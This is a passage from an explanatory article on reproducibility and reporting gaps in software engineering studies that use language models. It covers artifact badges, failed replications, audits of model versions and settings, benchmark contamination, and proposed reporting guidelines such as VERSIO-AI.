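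Badges are a weak guide to whether an artifact works. About half of the artifacts with a "Reusable" badge in Angermeir and colleagues' sample no longer met the badge's requirements a year later. Siddiq and colleagues found missing version information in half of the 34 badged papers from 2025, compared with 41% of all the papers from that year. *Empirical and Sustainability Aspects of Software Engineering Research* (2025) found expired links in nine of 177 papers, and two of those nine had an "Available" badge.

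### Does a failed reproduction refute the finding?

In the translation study, the original success rate was 79.9%, but 15 new runs averaged about 52%. Chance can't explain the gap, because the highest new run reached only 56%. The original artifact didn't specify the version of GPT-4 or include a ready-made environment for running the five programming languages, so Angermeir and colleagues had to choose a version and build the environment themselves. The model may have been different, the new environment may have rejected correct translations, or the original result may have been wrong, and we can't tell which from the reproduction.

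Saved outputs would help separate these explanations. If the original translations still scored about 80% in the new environment, the grading would probably be sound and the difference would come from what the model produced. Running the exact original version of the model would then show whether the version mattered.

The meaning of a failed replication also depends on the original claim. A lower score from a newer model can refute the claim that GPT models in general translate 80% of programs correctly, but not the claim that a particular version scored 80% on a particular date.

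The study of code summaries claimed an advantage for adding facts about the code to the prompt. With the newer version of GPT-3.5, this technique still did slightly better than a simpler prompt for Java but worse for Python and PHP. The original comparison may have been accurate for the model it used, but the advantage evidently doesn't carry over to every model, much as the custom proof system helped o4-mini but held back Claude Sonnet 4.5. This failure of external validity matters to anyone who wants to use the technique today.

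When a study is repeated, the trends sometimes stay the same even though the numbers change, but that isn't always evidence that the study reproduces. In the study of text-matching patterns, 21 of 26 values fell outside the new ranges. Angermeir and colleagues note that the trends stayed the same; for example, results improved between one attempt and ten. That improvement would be expected whether or not the study reproduced, because the chance of at least one success can't fall when a model gets more attempts.

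Newer models usually do at least as well as older ones, but Angermeir and colleagues point out that the translation scores and some summary scores went down. A prompt tuned for one version may work badly with the next.

If a provider has withdrawn the model, nobody can rerun the experiment. Most of the summary study used OpenAI's code-davinci-002, including the experiments that measured what each added fact contributed. Those findings have been neither confirmed nor refuted, although another team could test the same idea on a current model. Researchers can avoid this problem by using an open model and keeping a copy. Using an open model through a hosting company gives less protection, because the company can change the software that runs it without notice, as *Identical Runs, Different Results* notes.

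OpenAI says that the dated versions of its models don't change while they remain available. Angermeir and colleagues wanted to check this, but too few of the papers had recorded which version they used.

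## What do papers leave out, and would reporting rules help?

Papers leave out model versions, dates, settings, costs and how a benchmark may have leaked, and these gaps make studies hard to check. Several groups have counted these omissions, and others have written rules to prevent them.

### What audits of papers found

*Empirical and Sustainability Aspects of Software Engineering Research* examines 177 papers from ICSE that ran an experiment with at least one language model.

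| Share of papers with | 2023 (32 papers) | 2024 (55) | 2025 (90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A discussion of contamination | 18.8% | 25.5% | 42.2% |
| The settings used to generate output | 31.2% | 49.1% | 57.8% |
| A comparison with a method that uses no language model | 84.4% | 65.5% | 56.7% |
| Tests on more than one programming language | 31.2% | 32.7% | 22.2% |

Reporting improved over the three years, while non-LLM baselines became less common and the range of languages narrowed. Some of the improvement may come from a change in models. The most common model in the 2023 papers was CodeBERT, which turns code into numbers for another program to classify. It doesn't generate text, so settings such as temperature don't apply to it. By 2025, half of the papers used GPT-4, which has more settings to report.

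Some of the 58 papers that discussed contamination named the risk but did nothing to reduce it. Only three of the 177 papers set out to tackle contamination itself.

Language model researchers also seem less willing to submit their artifacts for checking. Only 18.6% of their papers had an "Artifact Available" badge, compared with 41.4% of the other ICSE papers from those years. Eighteen of the language model papers gave the monetary cost of their experiments, and none reported the energy used.

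Across all fields, Gringras and Salahshoor found an evaluation date in 18.4% of the papers whose full text they could read. For coding papers, the figure was about 5%. Among papers that tested a model with a reasoning mode, 21.2% reported whether it was on. In the rest, readers can't tell whether a low score is due to the model itself or to the reasoning mode being off.

The papers that introduce benchmarks have gaps too. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, started from two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores for the same model differed by about ten points. After an afternoon of reading, they couldn't tell whether the scores were comparable. They then rated 12 benchmark papers from 0 to 1 on how fully each disclosed its benchmark, scaffold, model settings, costs and types of failure. The eight papers on agent benchmarks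 averaged 0.38, and the four on older, non-agent benchmarks averaged 0.66. None of the eight gave the cost of running the models.

The 0.38 is a rough figure. One person did all the scoring and, for two of the papers, could read only the abstract and the project's website. SWE-bench got zero for its scaffold because the original study didn't use an agent, but another auditor might have marked that item "not applicable". The finding about missing costs is firmer because it depends less on judgement.

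A much larger survey covers 572 code benchmarks released between 2014 and 2025. According to Baltes and colleagues, it found that 82.5% of them did nothing about contamination, 84.2% had tests written without considering coverage, and 64.0% reported only a single run.

### When the model is a research tool

Some studies use a language model as a tool to study something else. A team might use GPT-4 to sort 10,000 bug reports into categories and then draw conclusions about how developers report bugs. If the model sorts badly, those conclusions may be wrong, and readers interested in bug reports may not think to ask how accurate the model was.

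*LLM-Assisted Empirical Software Engineering* (Gomes, Selb and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 software engineering studies that used language models for a total of 69 research tasks. The studies reported the model's version for 65 of the tasks. They reported the date of the experiment, or a comparison with an open model, much less often. For 11 tasks, the model's settings appeared only in the replication package.

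In a second analysis of the same 50 studies, Gomes and colleagues looked for any stated threat to validity from using the model. They found such a threat stated for 30 of the 69 tasks (43.5%). The model did 42 of the tasks with little human involvement, and researchers reported no threat for 20 of these. Some researchers may have checked the model's output carefully without listing its use as a threat, so the count doesn't measure how reliable their results were.

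### What researchers have proposed

Sallou, Durieux and Panichella made an early proposal in *Breaking the Silence*, which first appeared in 2023. They grouped the problems into closed models, hidden data leakage and reproducibility, and suggested remedies for each, such as archiving model versions, altering test data so that memorised answers fail, and repeating runs.

The most detailed rules for software engineering are the community guidelines by Baltes and colleagues. The 22 researchers began the work at a meeting in 2024 and last revised the guidelines in May 2026. Anyone who claims to follow the guidelines has to meet every "must" but can depart from a "should" by briefly explaining why. The table lists the main items.

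| Guideline | Must | Should |
|---|---|---|
| Declare the model's role | Say which model was used, how, and at what stage of the research | Give the purpose and the expected benefit |
| Report version and settings | Give the exact version, settings and experiment date, and describe any fine-tuning | Include default settings and reasons for choosing the model |
| Report system and prompts | Describe the whole tool, publish all prompts, and summarise the tools an agent could use | Explain how the prompts developed, and release the code |
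| Report session traces | In studies of people using models, share the full logs unless privacy prevents it | In other studies, share the logs and the agent's actions |
| Choose suitable baselines, benchmarks and metrics | Justify each benchmark and metric, and use statistical tests for comparisons | Repeat runs, analyse failures, and include a baseline without a language model |
| Include an open model | Do so in every benchmarking study | Do so in most other studies, with instructions for rerunning them |
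| Check outputs with people | If people rate outputs, define what they are rating and share the questionnaire or scale | Use human ratings where no benchmark measures the quality of interest |
| Report limitations | Discuss leakage, random variation, and whether results hold for other models and dates | Justify the resources used, and take steps to reduce each threat |

The guidelines make repeating an experiment a "should", not a "must", so a study with a single run can comply if the authors explain why they didn't repeat it. The guidelines also don't require a current model, so a 2026 study of GPT-4o mini can meet every "must".

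Gringras and Salahshoor's checklist, VERSIO-AI, focuses more on that problem. It has 13 items and applies to published claims about what a model can do, in any field. It covers the exact model, date, reasoning mode, tools, scaffold, prompting strategy and sampling settings. Gringras and Salahshoor want journals to enforce it, and they want funders to make grants conditional on it and help researchers pay for access to models. They call the current version a candidate and have invited comments.

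People who build benchmarks have their own checklists. HOW2BENCH follows a code benchmark from design to release, and *Measuring what Matters* is a more general checklist for construct validity. Baltes and colleagues recommend both. They also advise designers to hold back some tasks and to plant "canary strings", unique pieces of text whose later appearance in a model's output suggests that it trained on the benchmark.

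The proposals so far apply mostly to academic papers. Ganhotra is more concerned with the scores in product announcements, and imagines an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganises a team around it. His rule is that no leaderboard should appear without an audit trail. The trail would explain:

- how people reviewed the benchmark and which tasks they removed
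- what the tests require that the task descriptions leave out
- what the designers did to limit leakage
- how much uncertainty remains
- how the model scored on any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest

Existing audits of benchmarks often leave out the verdict on each task. OpenAI, for example, didn't publish its verdicts for SWE-bench Pro, so other people can't calculate a model's score on only the tasks that OpenAI considered sound.

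Leaked tasks help some models more than others, so subtracting the same correction from every score would be a mistake. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) instead recommends a separate record for each model, with its score on the public tasks, its score on similar tasks that were not public, and the uncertainty in both.

### What should come with "Model X fixes 62% of bugs"?

Suppose a paper's abstract reads "Model X fixes 62% of bugs". The reader can't tell which bugs the model was tested on, how many attempts it had, or how 62% compares with other methods. The following report, with invented numbers, would answer most of these questions in less than a page.

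| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Model | Model X, version of 3 March 2026, high reasoning effort, training data to January 2026 |
| Date | 10–12 June 2026 |
| Tasks | All 300 tasks in release 1.2 of the benchmark: reported bugs from 20 open-source Python projects |
| Set-up | Command-line agent, at most 75 steps, one attempt per task, no internet, later project history removed |
| Score | Mean of five runs 62.0%, range 60.3% to 63.7% |
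| Leakage | 54% on the 120 tasks newer than the training data, 67% on the other 180 |
| Comparison | In the same set-up, the previous version of Model X solved 55% and an open model 47% |
| Grader | Two engineers found 6 of 60 passing patches wrong and 4 of 40 failing patches right |
| Failures | Of 114 in an average run, 72 were wrong patches, 30 ran out of steps and 12 were technical faults |
| Cost | $0.90 per task |
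| Materials | Prompts, logs, patches and a result for every task in each run |

The five runs gave similar results, so the 62% isn't due to one lucky run. As an estimate for similar bugs in general, it has a margin of error of about 5 points either way, because 300 tasks are a small sample.

Judging by the grader check, the two kinds of error seem to nearly cancel out. If 10% of the passing patches are wrong and 10% of the failing ones are right, the corrected score is 0.62 × 0.90 + 0.38 × 0.10, or about 60%. The engineers checked only 100 patches, so this estimate could easily be off by several points.

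The gap between 54% and 67% suggests contamination, though the newer tasks may simply be harder. Someone with a private codebase should expect a result closer to 54%. The model might do better in another set-up, since 42 of the 114 failures came from the step limit or technical faults.

With this information, the authors could write a better abstract: "In June 2026, Model X solved 62% of 300 reported bugs in open-source Python projects, and 54% of those newer than its training data." This sentence doesn't imply that maintainers would accept the patches or that the model can fix bugs in Java, neither of which the report shows.

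### Is there evidence that reporting rules work?

The audits above can't show whether the community guidelines have changed reporting. Baltes and colleagues first submitted the guidelines to a journal in August 2025, after the last ICSE conference in the audit of 177 papers. The studies that Gomes and colleagues reviewed also date from 2025 or earlier. Authors were already reporting more about contamination and settings by then, so a later increase wouldn't necessarily be due to the guidelines.

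Medicine has had reporting guidelines for AI for longer. In an audit by Ko and colleagues, cited by Gringras and Salahshoor, 50.9% of 159 papers from leading medical journals gave the date when the researchers queried the model. Gringras and Salahshoor found 18.4% in their own mix of journals and fields. But the difference may arise because leading journals attract more careful authors or have stricter editors. TRIPOD-LLM, a medical guideline written specifically for language models, can't explain it, because the audited papers came out before that guideline.

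The same medical audit suggests that authors mostly report what is easy to report. Of the papers it covered, 96.9% gave the model's version, but only 49.1% gave the exact prompt, 15.1% dealt with random variation, and 6.3% reported whether the model had web access. Gomes and colleagues found a similar pattern in software engineering, where many more studies gave the model's version than the date. A checklist could therefore raise the average number of items reported without adding the most important ones.

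Reporting rules probably work better when somebody can refuse work that breaks them. For example, a leaderboard that requires repeated attempts can refuse a submission without them. Journals have less direct control, and Baltes and colleagues advise reviewers to treat most missing details as a minor revision. They don't want reviewers to reject a study for omitting information that researchers can't get, such as the hidden settings of a commercial model. This protects honest authors, but it also means that an author who leaves out a detail usually faces little penalty.

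### What the rules cost

Recording a model's version and the date takes a minute, and saving logs takes some planning but little money. Repeating runs and testing more models are expensive, because five runs cost five times as much as one and each additional model has to run on every task.

*Empirical and Sustainability Aspects of Software Engineering Research* also reports a survey of authors, with 57 responses. Respondents had spent between $200 and $50,000 on commercial models in the past year, and 56% didn't know whether they could keep paying for them. A strict rule requiring repeated runs could push less well-funded teams towards fewer tasks or weaker models.

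Cost can also explain why authors leave things out. Moghadasi and Ghaderi point out that testing a model on every task in a large agent benchmark can cost thousands of dollars, so it is reasonable to use only some. The harm comes from not reporting the selection. Requiring authors to explain how they chose their tasks would add almost no work, while requiring the full benchmark would exclude many teams.

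A proper leakage check is a research project in itself. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) traces where each benchmark's tasks and answers are publicly available, then finds comparable tasks from the same repositories, chosen without looking at how models did on them. It also screens both sets for descriptions that give away the answer and checks that its own scoring program works. Few teams that only want to test a new repair tool could also do all this. It makes more sense for a benchmark's owners to do the check once and publish the results for all its users.

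### Ticking the box

A paper can satisfy a reporting rule without giving the reader any useful information. For example, "Our results may be affected by data contamination" is true of almost every study in this field. Baltes and colleagues warn against lists of general threats that don't explain how each one applies to the study. In the invented report, "54% on the 120 tasks newer than the training data" is about as short and gives the reader a specific result to judge.

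*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) examines what 41 documents disclose, including 12 system cards (the reports developers publish with new models). Its scoring rules give only limited credit for an assurance without a stated method of preventing contamination.

Even a real test for contamination, such as rewording a benchmark's questions, can give false reassurance. A developer could train a model on reworded questions and then pass. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, planted contamination and found that a rewording test missed a substantial share of the effect. They recommend reporting the range of score inflation that the test can't rule out, and warn against calling a model "uncontaminated" because it passed.

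### What companies don't disclose

Academic guidelines can't make a company reveal its training data or the prompts inside its products. Researchers who study a commercial tool often can't observe which actions it took. The community guidelines require them to report what they can find out and list the rest as a limitation.

Model developers may also be disclosing less than before. The Foundation Model Transparency Index rates how much they reveal about their models, and Gringras and Salahshoor cite a fall in its average score from 58 to 40.

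An audit trail for a published score also might not reveal the scores that a company chose not to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that a few companies could test several private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard for general AI systems, and make only the best result public. One of them had tested 27 versions.

Suppose a company tests 27 equally good versions once each on a coding benchmark, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the median Bjarnason and colleagues found for coding agents. The best of the 27 would score about 3 points too high on average, by luck alone. Readers could allow for this only if the audit trail included the number of versions tested.

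### An open model or a current one?

Two aims of these rules conflict. Baltes and colleagues want every benchmarking study to include an open model so that other teams can repeat at least that part of the work. Gringras and Salahshoor want conclusions about AI to rest on current models. The strongest models are usually commercial, and their owners can change or withdraw them at any time.

Teams that can afford to use both an open and a commercial model should do so, and many already do. In the audit of ICSE papers, the share using both rose from 18.8% in 2023 to 46.7% in 2025. The open model stays the same, so later researchers can use it to check their replication. If another team gets the original score with the open model but not with the commercial one, its replication is probably sound, and the commercial model has probably changed.

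A team that can test either an open model or the strongest available model, but not both, should choose based on its claim. An open model can support a claim such as "adding test results to the prompt helps this model", and other people can then check it for years. A claim about what language models can't do needs the strongest model available, even if nobody can rerun the test later. Saving the outputs reduces this problem, because others can grade them again.

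Open models can also be expensive to use. Some authors in the survey had spent between $3,000 and $40,000 on hardware in a year. Many developers release an open model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) but not its training data, so researchers can rerun the model but can't search the data for leaked answers.

### What disclosure can't repair

Suppose a team tests GPT-4o mini once, without tools, on 50 functions with unreliable labels, and reports all of this. Another team could easily repeat the study and would probably get a similar result, but it would still be poor evidence about whether language models can find vulnerabilities. Moghadasi and Ghaderi likewise note that their scores measure how much a paper discloses, not whether its result is right.

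Some of the community guidelines improve the study itself as well as its description. Adding an open model, repeating runs or having people check the output produces better evidence. But following the guidelines can't make 50 badly labelled functions a good sample, and that problem should be fixed before the experiment starts. It is therefore more useful to fill in the checklist while planning a study than just before submission.

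Disclosure can also let other researchers correct flawed results. Aggarwal and Hu could regrade failed patches from the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard because they had the patches. With only the percentage scores, they could have shown that some tests were unfair, but not how many rejected patches would pass fairer tests.
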